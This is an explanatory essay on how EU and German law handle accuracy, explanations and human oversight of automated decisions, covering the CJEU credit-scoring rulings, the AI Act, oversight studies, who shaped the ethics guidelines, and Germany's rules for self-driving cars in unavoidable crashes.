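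A credit agency therefore can't avoid Article 22 just because somebody at the bank signs the refusal. But the judges didn't say how closely lenders must follow a score before they count as drawing strongly on it. Article 22 clearly applies if a bank refuses 98 of every 100 applicants with low scores, but it may not apply if loan officers look into each case and approve 40 of them.

Under the ruling, agencies like SCHUFA can still produce credit scores, but only if one of the three exceptions applies. The judges left the German court to decide whether German law provided one.

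### A €10 phone contract in Austria

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) dealt with what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone company refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had automatically assessed her as not creditworthy enough. The agency told her only that it had given certain social and demographic facts about her "equal weighting". According to the Vienna court that heard her case, the information she received also showed her credit to be very good, which contradicted the assessment behind the refusal.

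An Austrian court had ruled in 2019 that the agency broke the GDPR. But the city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, thought the agency had told CK enough, so she sued again. An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought CK needed the formula, her value on each factor and the ranges of data that the agency treated alike. The expert also wanted the agency to list the scores it had produced with the same method over a year, so that CK could check its explanation.

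The Court of Justice instead held that the agency must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" in a form CK could understand, even if the calculation was complicated. Giving her a formula would not be enough, because it would not be concise and intelligible. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

If the agency thinks an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must show the material to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see. The judges rejected an Austrian rule that normally put trade secrets first. In Wisconsin, by contrast, neither Eric Loomis nor the judge could see the formula behind his COMPAS score.

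Even if its model is a black box, an agency can say what would have changed the result by running the model again with different data. Suppose CK's score passes when the agency changes her time at her current address from one year to five. Telling her this would be accurate, which a post hoc explanation from a second model may not be. But it can still mislead her. If she would also have passed had she been ten years older or lived in a richer district, the agency could mention only the first change. CK would have no way of knowing, so somebody independent needs to be able to test the model.

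After these two rulings, a customer who loses a loan or contract because of a score can obtain:

- the personal data behind the score, and the score itself, so that she can have mistakes corrected
- an explanation in plain language of which data the agency used and how they led to the result
- a person who will hear her side and reconsider the decision

An applicant who is refused a loan can't insist on seeing the formula, and nobody has to give her the loan. She may also have to wait a long time. CK won her first case in 2019, but more than five years later the Court of Justice was still deciding what that ruling entitled her to, and it left the final decision to the court in Vienna.

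### Accuracy in the AI Act

European law covers accuracy, which is missing from Jobin and colleagues' list of principles. *Article 15* of the AI Act, as published online by the European Commission, requires a high-risk system to have "an appropriate level of accuracy" and perform consistently for as long as it is in use. In the SCHUFA case, the judges said that under the GDPR, any national law authorising automated decisions must require suitable statistical methods and measures to minimise errors.

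The AI Act's four main provisions on accuracy, explanation and oversight differ in how specific they are and whom they help.

| AI Act | Who must act | Main duty | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 13, transparency | Provider | Give deployers instructions that state the system's accuracy, limits and risks | How much transparency is enough |
| Article 14, human oversight | Provider, with measures for the deployer | Enable people to monitor, overrule and stop the system | How many errors they should catch |
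| Article 15, accuracy | Provider | Achieve appropriate, consistent performance and declare it | What level is appropriate |
| Article 86, explanation | Deployer | Explain the AI's role and the main elements of a decision to the person affected | How detailed the explanation should be |

Article 15 requires providers to state an accuracy figure, so an employer can compare hiring tools before buying one. But it sets no minimum and doesn't specify how to measure accuracy. It directs the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks. Until benchmarks exist, a provider could pick a flattering measure, such as how often its hiring tool matches recruiters' past choices. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, find legal shortcomings in other parts of the article.

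"Consistently" in Article 15 means that the system's performance should stay steady, not that it should treat like cases alike. A credit model could be right 90 percent of the time every month and still give two neighbours with identical finances different answers.

The European Commission's *Article 14*, the most detailed of the four, lists five things an overseer must be able to do: understand the system's limits and notice malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on a machine), interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. For some systems that identify people from their faces or other physical features, two people must normally confirm each match. The list covers only an overseer's abilities, so someone who could do all five things but missed every error might still satisfy it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight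 Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that it remains hard to define when oversight is effective.

The European Commission's *Article 13* requires transparency for deployers, not for the people they judge. Providers must make a system clear enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it properly, but they have to describe its ability to explain that output only "where applicable". The article doesn't ban black boxes. A provider choosing between an accurate opaque model and a less accurate interpretable one could probably sell the first if it tested the model well and gave deployers good instructions.

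### Explanations when a person makes the decision

The GDPR's rules create an odd incentive, because adding human oversight may reduce the explanation a customer gets. Customers have a clear right to an explanation when a machine in effect decides alone. If a bank adds a loan officer who really weighs each case, Article 22 no longer applies, and its customers may lose that right.

Article 86 of the AI Act is meant to cover such cases. According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, a person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" when a deployer bases a decision on a high-risk system's output, even if a human made the final decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person, who must also consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

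The right covers only the uses listed in an annex to the Act, such as employment, education and credit. Most diagnostic software is high-risk because it is a medical device, not because it is on that list, so a patient usually can't rely on Article 86 to find out why an AI diagnosed a stroke. The British jurors would probably have approved of this gap, since they wanted explanations in recruitment much more than in medicine. But it comes from how the Act treats products that already have their own safety laws, and there is no sign that legislators were following public opinion.

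Article 86 also applies only where no other EU law gives the same right. An article from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms in society, argues that the right may therefore add little to the GDPR in practice. Consumer groups value it more, and BEUC, which represents them in Brussels, says in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that it successfully campaigned for the right. So the demand for explanations came at least partly from an organisation that speaks for consumers, although its priorities may differ from those of most consumers.

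### What applies in December 2026

In November 2025, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments to simplify the EU's digital laws. The part on AI came into force on 27 July 2026, days before most of the high-risk duties were due to start. Those duties now start on 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas such as hiring, education and essential services, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Articles 13, 14 and 15 are therefore not yet binding.

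It is less clear whether Article 86 applies yet. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* explains that the new dates apply to Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. On a literal reading, it has applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the EU postponed the rules that define them. A bank could argue that it has no high-risk systems until December 2027, so a customer it refused would be wiser to rely on the GDPR.

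The GDPR may also change. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objected that the Commission wanted to abandon the general ban on automated decisions and make them easier. The Council, which represents the member states, seems to have resisted. In March, the digital rights network EDRi reported in *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that an early Council draft appeared to leave out the changes to Article 22.

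In October, the Council announced its negotiating position on the GDPR in *Digital rulebook* (2026). It has to agree a final text with the European Parliament, whose members have proposed more than 1,000 amendments, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*. Until the two sides agree, Article 22 remains as it was when the Court of Justice interpreted it.

Britain has already made a change like the one AK Europa feared. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR, so automated decisions with serious effects are now generally allowed instead of generally banned. The safeguards are still similar to the EU's.

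In the UK, a decision counts as automated if no human had "meaningful" involvement in it. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 22A*, an unofficial copy of the new text, shows that anyone judging this must consider how far the decision was reached by profiling. An employee who approves every score without reading the file therefore shouldn't count as meaningful involvement. But the two credit rulings came after Britain left the EU, so British courts may consider them but aren't bound by them. A court could still accept a British credit agency's argument that only its clients make decisions, as SCHUFA claimed.

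### Can overseers catch a system's errors?

Article 14 rests on the assumption that a person with the right tools and training will make a system safer. Ben Green tested this assumption in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), a review of 41 policies. Some restricted fully automated decisions, others required officials to have the power to overrule the system, and others demanded "meaningful" human input. Green found no good evidence for any of these approaches. People tended to defer to an algorithm's bad advice, and when they did overrule it, they often made the decision worse.

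Green also objects that oversight can make a bad system look acceptable. An agency can answer criticism by pointing to the official who has the final say, then blame that official when something goes wrong. In Poland, job centre staff could overrule a system that sorted unemployed people into three groups, but AlgorithmWatch reported in 2019 that they did so in fewer than one case in a hundred. Staff may have rarely overruled the system because it was usually right, but some lacked the time to question it or feared trouble with their supervisors.

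Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Working together improved on the humans' results when the humans were better than the AI, but adding a human made the results worse when the AI was better. Explanations from the AI made no significant difference.

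A simple calculation helps to explain this pattern. Suppose a system gives yes-or-no answers, so that reversing a wrong answer makes it right and reversing a right answer makes it wrong. An overseer then improves the results only if:

share of wrong answers reversed ÷ share of right answers reversed > accuracy ÷ (1 − accuracy)

If a system is 75 percent accurate, an overseer reduces the total number of errors only if she is more than three times as likely to reverse a wrong answer as a right one. At 95 percent accuracy, she has to be more than 19 times as likely, and at 99 percent, more than 99 times. For example, if a system decides on 1,000 loans and gets 950 right, a loan officer who reverses 40 percent of its errors and 4 percent of its correct decisions fixes 20 errors but creates 38 new ones, so the total rises from 50 to 68.

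Oversight therefore becomes harder to justify on grounds of accuracy as systems improve, unless overseers concentrate on cases where the system is likely to be wrong. Suppose the loan officer reviews only applications where the model is unsure and is right 60 percent of the time. To avoid lowering accuracy, she then needs to be only one and a half times as likely to reverse a wrong answer as a right one. The GDPR's review on request may have a similar advantage, if people who request it are more likely than others to have received a wrong decision.

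The experiments are a limited test of Article 14. In most of them, people used an AI to help with every case, and researchers measured average accuracy. A person watching for rare but disastrous malfunctions has a different job, and might be worth having even if she slightly lowered average accuracy. People also don't always know in advance whether the human or the AI is better. If a hospital uses a model on patients unlike those in its training data, the doctors may be more accurate than the model.

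Newer studies do little to restore confidence, though. Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 American doctors written cases to diagnose and let half of the doctors use GPT-4, a language model. Those with GPT-4 scored 76 percent and the others 74 percent, but GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. The researchers had written careful instructions for the model, while the doctors had no training in how to do this, so part of the gap may reflect how people used it. In the MASAI trial, radiologists with AI found more cancers than those without it, but the trial can't show whether they did better than AI alone because no group of women was screened that way.

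Overseers may also fail to prevent discrimination. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's research service, tested this with 1,400 hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025). The professionals were as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as a fair one. Even with the fair AI, their own biases influenced their choices. Interviews suggested that they put their company's interests ahead of fairness. American judges have also had mixed results with overrides.

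Before agencies use a system, Green wants them to show that it is suitable and that their form of oversight works, and then to let the public review the evidence. A regulator could ask for something similar under Article 14. For example, it might insert known errors into overseers' normal work and count how many they catch and how many of the system's correct answers they reverse.

### What accuracy tests leave out

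Defenders of oversight can reply that it has purposes besides catching errors, the first of which is accountability. OQ's problem was that the lender and the credit agency could each say the other was responsible. If a named person has to approve a refusal, the customer knows whom to question and a court knows whom to call as a witness. This works only if that person had the time and authority to decide differently. Otherwise she takes the blame for a system she couldn't control, as Green warns, and it would be fairer to hold the organisation responsible.

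The other reason is dignity. In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), the legal scholars Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argue that in a democracy, those who judge others should themselves be open to judgment. A juror knows she could one day be the defendant, a position no machine can be in. Their argument doesn't depend on jurors being more accurate than machines. It is strongest for criminal trials and much weaker for a €10 phone contract.

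Dignity may also require that somebody listen. A few of the British jurors wanted police officers to hear an offender's remorse, which an accuracy test would not measure. But a clerk who approves 400 refusals a day without meeting anyone does little for the dignity of the people she refuses, so this is a stronger reason to give people a hearing when they want one, as Article 22 does, than to have an employee check every score.

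Even where oversight serves these purposes, it can lead to more errors, and people may reasonably disagree about how many to accept. The loan officer in the example made 18 more mistakes per 1,000 decisions than the system would have made alone. Some borrowers might accept that in return for a person who can hear their side, but stroke patients would have much more to lose from 18 extra wrong diagnoses.

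## Whose values and interests shaped the expert lists

The AI Act's rules on transparency, human oversight and accuracy go back to the High-Level Expert Group on AI, which the European Commission set up in 2018. In its impact assessment for the Act, the Commission describes the group as the start of the preparatory work. Companies held more seats in the group than any other kind of organisation, and ethicists held very few. One of those ethicists, the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger, accused companies of using ethics debates to delay regulation. But ethicists, auditors and lawyers can also gain from the rules they recommend, so their motives need checking too.

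### Fifty-two experts, four of them philosophers

The Commission chose 52 people from 500 applications, according to AlgorithmWatch, a research and campaign group that held one of the seats. In slides for the European Parliament, Metzinger (2019) counted 23 members from companies, 19 from academia and 10 from civil society. Only four were philosophers. Klöver and Fanta, in *No red lines*, counted 26 industry members, half the group, because they included lobbying associations. They also note that the chairman sat on the supervisory board of the software company SAP, which had another representative in the group, and that the group had no academic specialist in data protection.

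Members of the European Parliament later asked the Commission to explain this mix. Breton (2022), answering for the Commission, said that the group also had to write recommendations on policy and investment, so it needed people who knew about research, business and law. He added that it needed enough companies to cover different sizes and sectors. This is a good reason to include many companies in a group that advises on investment, but a weaker one for having the same people write the ethics guidelines. By the end, 23 of the group's 50 members still came from industry, while six came from civil society.

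Experts who applied as individuals had to declare their interests, and the Commission checked the declarations for conflicts. But the press investigation *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* reports that the philosopher Luciano Floridi and many other advisers had extensive funding ties to large technology companies. These ties are a reason to look closely at what the advisers recommended but don't show that anyone changed their advice.

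### The seven requirements

The group published a first draft in December 2018 and received more than 500 comments on it by the following February, according to the European Commission's *Draft Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2018). It presented the final text on 8 April 2019. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) lists seven requirements:

- human agency and oversight
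- technical robustness and safety
- privacy and data governance
- transparency
- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness
- societal and environmental well-being
- accountability

Human oversight shares the first heading here, though it had no heading of its own in the count of 84 guidelines. The group described three forms of oversight, in which a person can step into each decision ("human in the loop"), monitor the system as it runs ("on the loop"), or decide whether, when and how to use it ("in command"). Accuracy comes under technical robustness, together with reliability and reproducibility. Explanations come under transparency and should suit the person receiving them.

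Klöver and Fanta report that the guidelines let people demand an explanation when a system decisively affects their lives, while acknowledging that explanations may make the system less accurate. But the guidelines don't specify how much accuracy to give up for an explanation. Nobody yet knew how to provide such explanations reliably, and Sabine Köszegi, a member of the expert group, said its work had mainly shown that explainability needed more research.

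Organisations tested the group's voluntary checklist in the second half of 2019, and the final version appeared in July 2020.

### What the philosopher on the committee objected to

Metzinger's main complaint was about how the group handled bans. It had asked him and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, to propose "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow. After several workshops, their list included research on autonomous weapons, scoring citizens as China does, and automatically identifying people by their faces. According to Klöver and Fanta, industry members then pushed to remove the term "red lines" from the whole document. The final version mentions "tensions" between principles, which organisations should weigh and document.

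Metzinger calls this sort of thing "ethics washing", which he defines as cultivating ethical debates to delay, avoid or replace regulation. In the extracts in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, he describes the guidelines as a compromise he isn't proud of, but still the best text in the world on the subject. Haggstrom (2019) shares his disappointment in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. Haggstrom isn't neutral, since he had worked with Metzinger on passages that the group left out.

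Industry was not responsible for every deletion. A section on long-term risks, such as AI that becomes conscious or escapes human control, shrank to a footnote. Klöver and Fanta report that Floridi and the ethicist Virginia Dignum had threatened to leave the group if the section stayed.

Metzinger thought the guidelines did too little on explanations. In his slides, he lists "explicability" among the unsolved problems and says the text glosses over it with words such as "traceability" and "auditability", which mean something different. A bank can log which version of its model refused an applicant and let an inspector examine the log, even if nobody can tell the applicant why she was refused. Companies might well prefer a duty to keep logs to a duty to explain. But Klöver and Fanta describe industry pressure over red lines (the uses of AI to forbid) and over how dangerous AI should sound,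 and none over explanations or oversight. So the best evidence of lobbying in the group doesn't show that companies wrote the two requirements on which experts and the public are supposed to disagree.

### How one ethics institute scored accuracy

In February 2020 the European Commission published a White Paper with options for regulating AI and invited comments until June. It received more than 1,250, according to *Interim Report on Consultation of AI White Paper* (Wahl, 2020). One came from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, a non-profit research organisation that had discussed the White Paper at two public workshops. Its response is a rare case of an ethics body scoring both accuracy and explanation on the same form.

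The form asked respondents to rate the importance of various concerns about AI from 1 to 5, and then the importance of various legal requirements. In the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *European Commission's Whitepaper on AI 2020* (2020), the order of the scores differs between the two questions.

| | Score as a concern | Score as a legal requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 4 ("AI is not always accurate") | 5 (robustness and accuracy) |
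| Explanation | 5 (actions that nobody can explain) | 2 (information on a system's purpose and nature) |
| Human oversight | not on the list | 3 |

Accuracy was the only one of the six concerns that scored below 5. The institute called it "crucial" but argued that the harm comes from what people do with an inaccurate system. People may trust it too much because it looks mathematical, or have no way to appeal its decisions. That reasoning doesn't justify choosing explanations over accuracy, because a system that makes fewer errors also leaves fewer people needing to appeal.

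The low score for information is partly due to wording, since telling people what a system is for doesn't explain a decision to them. The institute did want explanations, and it proposed a "right to negotiate" that would let a person learn the reasons for a decision, argue that some were wrong and supply new data. It also wanted the required degree of explainability to vary with the use.

The ethics institute's middling score for oversight came with a warning about "token humans", who watch over a system without understanding it or trust it too much. Many lay people in the British, Danish and American surveys supported a human role without that caveat. On this point the institute was more sceptical than the public, although the public is usually portrayed as the more sceptical of the two.

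SHERPA (2020), a research consortium, also replied to the White Paper. Its first recommendation was to make protection from harm the main objective. Neither reply gives explanation priority over the other values.

### What AI practitioners and the public chose

Jakesch and colleagues compared the public with people who work on AI. After removing people who failed attention checks, they analysed survey answers from 516 of 743 Americans chosen to match the census, 607 of 755 crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online) and 140 of 175 AI practitioners.

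Each participant first picked the five most important of twelve values. In the representative sample, 76 percent picked safety, and more than 60 percent picked performance, privacy and accountability. Jakesch and colleagues defined performance as accuracy, consistency and speed. Practitioners picked fairness, inclusiveness, dignity and solidarity more often than the public did, and safety and performance less often.

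Participants then rated seven of the values for particular systems. The researchers' statistical model puts these ratings on a scale that seems to run from 0 to 1. For a white man in the representative sample judging a bank's loan system, the model gives 0.83 for performance, 0.77 for transparency and 0.62 for autonomy, the only value rated lower than transparency. Crowdworkers rated transparency 0.03 lower than the representative sample did, and practitioners rated it 0.09 lower, about a third of a point on the original five-point scale. The type of system affected transparency ratings more than the respondent's job did, as they were 0.16 lower for a film recommender than for the bank's system.

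The people who build AI seem to care somewhat less about transparency than the public does. If "experts" means developers, the claim that experts demand explanations and the public doesn't is backwards.

The last task put pairs of values in conflict. In the table, a positive baseline means the same white man leans towards the first value in the pair. The other two columns show how far crowdworkers and practitioners differ from the representative sample.

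| Conflict | Baseline | Crowdworkers | Practitioners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy or performance | 0.26 | −0.08 | −0.06 |
| Privacy or fairness | 0.10 | +0.05 | +0.11 |
| Performance or fairness | −0.06 | +0.15 | −0.09 |
| Safety or autonomy | 0.10 | +0.06 | −0.08 |
| Safety or transparency | 0.16 | +0.02 | +0.06 |

Only the crowdworkers' 0.15 is statistically significant, and it is puzzling because crowdworkers lean towards performance in the model but away from it in the article's text. All three groups put safety above transparency. The public split almost evenly between performance and fairness, but the choice depended on the system. People favoured performance for medical diagnosis and fairness for bank loans.

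Practitioners valued fairness more than the public did, but the difference is not statistically significant after controlling for politics and other characteristics. About 52 percent of practitioners called themselves liberal, compared with 26 percent of the public, and Jakesch and colleagues estimate that this explains about 27 percent of the fairness gap. Recruitment could explain more of it. The researchers found 156 of the 175 practitioners through an open call on Twitter, which probably attracted people who already cared about responsible AI.

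None of the five pairs sets transparency against performance, so the survey can't show how much accuracy either group would give up for an explanation. In the question about safety, developers keep the system's decision process opaque to reduce the risk of harm, not to improve performance. Human oversight isn't among the twelve values.

### Two groups that both want more control

*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), a later and larger Pew comparison, draws on 2024 surveys of 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts. Of the experts, 56 percent expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17 percent of the public. Yet 57 percent of experts and 55 percent of the public wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives, and majorities of both groups worried more about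 too little regulation than too much.

The public and experts also shared some worries about AI systems. Two thirds of the public and 70 percent of experts were highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI, and 55 percent of each group were highly concerned about biased decisions. The public worried much more than experts did about losing human connection (57 percent against 37 percent). Many respondents in the British liver survey had a similar fear about healthcare. But a person who wants more control over AI in her own life may want to switch it off and have no view on whether a loan officer should be able to overrule it.

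Most of these experts are not ethicists. Pew found them through author and speaker lists from 21 AI conferences, only some of which dealt with ethics, and Jakesch and colleagues sought people whose work related to AI or machine learning. No published survey seems to have asked samples of ethicists and the public the same questions about accuracy, explanation and oversight. The Commission's consultation came close, because citizens and ethics institutes filled in the same form. But the respondents chose to take part, and the Commission's summary groups them into categories such as citizens, businesses and academics, so readers can't separate out the ethicists' answers.

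Researchers could make the comparison cheaply by asking a few hundred ethicists to choose among the three systems that the British jurors voted on and seeing whether the ethicists also choose the opaque one for strokes. They would have to decide who counts as an ethicist, and it would make sense to include ones who have never written about AI.

### Who gains from each requirement

Doctors may want to make the final decision partly to protect their work and status. Other groups also stand to gain or lose from the requirements.

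| Requirement | Who could gain | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations of decisions | Researchers who develop explanation methods, through grants and sales; lawyers, through more grounds for a claim | Companies, which must build the explanations and may reveal trade secrets |
| Human oversight | Staff whose approval becomes compulsory; companies that want somebody to blame | Employers, and people harmed by bad overrides |
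| Records and audits | Auditors and consultants, through fees | Companies, especially small ones |
| Voluntary or vague duties | Companies, which avoid costs and postpone binding law | People whom a system harms |
| Research and training in AI ethics | University ethicists, through posts and grants | Taxpayers |

Someone can gain from a rule without that gain being the reason it exists. Firefighters gain from fire safety rules, which may still be good rules. To test the charge that experts serve themselves, we need predictions that would follow if they did, but not if they served the public.

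### Do experts' views follow their interests?

If interests drive opinions, people with similar knowledge should disagree depending on who employs them and what they stand to lose. McClain and colleagues found some evidence of this. Sixty percent of experts at universities had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39 percent of experts at private companies. Self-interest would produce this gap, but it may also exist because company employees know more about their employers' safeguards, or because people who distrust companies stay at universities.

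In the European Commission's consultation, most businesses agreed that the law had gaps or that new law was needed, but by a smaller majority than other groups. According to a summary of the Commission's impact assessment, industry and public authorities agreed with limiting the new duties to high-risk systems, while citizens and civil society were more likely to object. The Act adopted this limit, which puts the final law closer to what companies wanted than to what citizens wanted. This doesn't prove that lawmakers adopted the limit to satisfy companies, because it was also a sensible way to avoid burdening harmless software.

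Developers also rated transparency and accountability lower than the public did, as we might expect of people who would have to do the extra work. But they chose fairness more often, even though making a system fair is also extra work.

Self-interested ethicists would likely ask for money and prefer duties that require ethicists to carry them out. Metzinger did ask for money, proposing in his slides that 12.5 percent of the investment go to a European ethics hub and a teaching network across all European universities. He represented an association of 850 universities in the group, according to Metzinger and Coeckelbergh's *Und was ist mit der Ethik?*. Times Higher Education reports that he urged a conference of university leaders to take the debate "out of the hands of the industry".

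But self-interest doesn't explain his other demands. He fought for a flat ban on scoring citizens, which would give ethicists little to do once it became law, whereas a duty to weigh and document "tensions" could keep them busy for years. He also wanted binding rules with full democratic legitimacy, which would move decisions from ethics committees to parliaments.

Ethicists also often argue against principles their own profession promotes, which would be unlikely if they were protecting their income. Alex John London and Babic and colleagues, for example, both argued against insisting on explainability. The Montreal institute scored human oversight at 3 out of 5. Its founder was also an engineer at Microsoft, yet its submission asked for compulsory requirements on low-risk systems too, which would cost a company like Microsoft more.

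Lay people in several countries call explanations important and want a human to be responsible, which suggests that professionals aren't the only ones who stand to benefit from explanations and oversight. BEUC, the consumer organisation that campaigned for the AI Act's right to an explanation, had a seat in the expert group, where its representative Ursula Pachl complained that industry dominated. Public demand can therefore explain why both requirements are on the list. It can't justify putting them ahead of accuracy, but the group's guidelines didn't rank their seven requirements.

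Interests better explain why the duties are weak. Companies helped remove the red lines, the guidelines stayed voluntary, and the Act sets no minimum accuracy and requires no test of whether overseers catch errors. Legislators had a legitimate reason for some of this, since no single accuracy threshold suits both a stroke scan and a job application. But they could have required companies to measure how well their overseers perform, and a legislature concerned only with protecting the public would have had good reason to.

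The evidence about auditors and lawyers is much thinner. New York's hiring law gave auditors paid work, but that doesn't show they lobbied for it. The best place to look would be the submissions that auditing firms, law firms and sellers of explanation software made while the EU was drafting the AI Act. If they asked for yearly audits and technical reports while consumer groups asked for reasons for decisions and a way to appeal, comparing those requests with the final text would show whose version of transparency was adopted.

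## Who should set the requirements: the German rules for automated driving

The European Commission's expert group never ranked its seven requirements, so it is hard to say exactly where it and the public disagree. A German panel had taken a clearer position in June 2017, when it ruled that a self-driving car must never choose its victims by age. The following year, researchers published an online experiment in which people around the world tended to spare the young. German law followed the panel's position. The dispute is a good test case for who should decide when experts and the public openly disagree, although it wasn't about explanations.

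### The commission's rule

The transport minister appointed the 14 members of the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017). Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court, chaired it. The others included law professors, philosophers, engineers, a Catholic bishop, managers from Daimler and Volkswagen, and the heads of the national motoring club and consumer federation. They heard outside experts and tried out experimental cars, but they mention no survey or public consultation in their account of the procedure.

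Rule 9 of their 20 rules deals with crashes that a car cannot avoid:

- The car may not distinguish between people by age, sex, or physical or mental constitution.
- Nobody may "offset" victims against one another.
- General programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable.
- People who create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who are not involved.

The ban on offsetting victims seems to conflict with the permission to reduce injuries. The commission starts from a 2006 judgment in which the Constitutional Court rejected a law allowing the air force to shoot down hijacked planes. The judges held that killing innocent passengers to save others treats them as mere instruments. The commission argues that programming a car is different because nobody knows beforehand who the victims will be. At that point, a program that lowers the risk to every road user equally is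 in everyone's interest, including that of the eventual victims. The commission compares this to vaccination, which is in the interest even of the few people it harms. But the members refused to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several. They also couldn't agree on what it should do when several people are already in imminent danger.

The vaccination argument is much weaker for age. Suppose 100 cars must each hit either a child or a pensioner. If the cars choose at random, about 50 children and 50 pensioners die. If they always spare the child, 100 pensioners die. The total is the same, but pensioners face twice the risk, so they have no selfish reason to accept the rule in advance. Those who would spare the child are counting years of life instead of lives. Christoph Lütge, a member of the commission, rejected any such choice in TUM's *World’s first ethical guidelines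 for automated driving* on the grounds that "human dignity is inviolable".

### Forty million decisions

In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) reported results from a website they had launched in June 2016. Users saw a driverless car that was about to kill one of two groups of characters and clicked on the outcome they preferred. Each session had 13 dilemmas, one of them completely random. The other 12 tested six contrasts, such as young against old, more people against fewer, and humans against pets. The website also randomly varied whether the car had to swerve, whether one group was inside it, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally.

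The researchers collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Users' probability of sparing the young was 0.49 higher than their probability of sparing the old. If one group had to die each time, users spared the young about 75 percent of the time and the old about 25 percent.

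This preference was weaker in a group of mostly Asian countries and stronger in a group of mostly Latin American ones. A carmaker that wanted to follow public opinion would therefore have to choose which countries' opinion to follow.

Users were volunteers who had found the website, and many were men in their twenties and thirties. Of more than 2.3 million users, 492,921, about a fifth, answered the questions about themselves. Among them, differences in age, gender, education, income, politics or religion did not reverse any of the preferences. This is only partly reassuring, because older people who enjoy an online game about car crashes may not think like other older people. A larger sample of such volunteers wouldn't solve the problem. Awad and colleagues warn policymakers not to treat the data as decisive.

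The format could also have exaggerated support for using age, because users couldn't say that the car should ignore it. Someone who held that view could have clicked at random, but she might have saved the child because she had to save somebody. She might also save a child in a game and still oppose a law that ranks people by age. A third button that left the choice to chance would have helped to distinguish these views.

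Users of the website also knew exactly who would die, whereas a real car would have to estimate this. If its camera system misclassified a short adult as a child, a rule based on age could make the car kill someone the public would have chosen to spare.

### What German law adopted

In August 2017, the government adopted a plan to implement the commission's rules, according to Bird & Bird's *German Government to adopt ethical rules for automated driving*. The ban on using personal features then appeared in the federal government's bill on autonomous driving, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021). Under the bill, if a car can't avoid endangering one life or another, its crash-avoidance system may not weigh those lives by personal features. The explanatory notes credit the commission, give age as an example of a personal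 feature, and cite the constitution's protection of life and human dignity.

Experts wrote the rule, but elected politicians made it binding. The Bundestag (2021), Germany's parliament, held a public hearing on the bill in May, and the bill became law in July. The clause on personal features doesn't cover the number of people at risk, so it leaves open whether a car may hit one person to avoid hitting five.

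The bill also required a form of human oversight. A "technical supervisor", who must be a human being and not an institution, has to be able to switch the car off at any time. According to the government's notes, international traffic rules required a responsible person. The supervisor doesn't have to watch the car constantly, and the car must refuse any manoeuvre she orders that it calculates would endanger people. This prevents some of the harmful overrides that worry critics of human oversight.

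The rules have had little effect on the roads so far. *Autonomes Fahren* (May 2026), a paper by the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages), found that cars able to drive themselves within approved areas were not yet in significant use. Awad and colleagues had predicted a strong backlash when a driverless car first sacrificed children, but there has been little chance to test this.

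### Should the public have the last word?

People who bear a risk have a good claim to decide whether to accept it, but the majority who choose a rule may not be the people it endangers. Many Moral Machine users were young, for example, while a rule that favors the young would mainly endanger the old.

Supporters of the rule can reply that everyone who is old was once young, so each person would benefit from the rule early in life and be disadvantaged by it later. This is a good answer for people who live under the rule from childhood, but someone who is 80 when it starts would only be disadvantaged. The argument also doesn't justify favouring people by sex, because most people stay the same sex for life.

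Another argument for public authority is that experts have not been shown to judge values better than other people. Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, point out that ethicists disagree about whether to divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one. Utilitarians, who want to maximise total well-being, would divert it. Some philosophers who believe in strict moral duties would not, and a strict egalitarian might toss a coin to give all six people an equal chance. Philosophers' intuitions also change with how a case is worded. Savulescu and colleagues warn that relying on these intuitions alone would replace the tyranny of the majority with "the tyranny of the unusual few".

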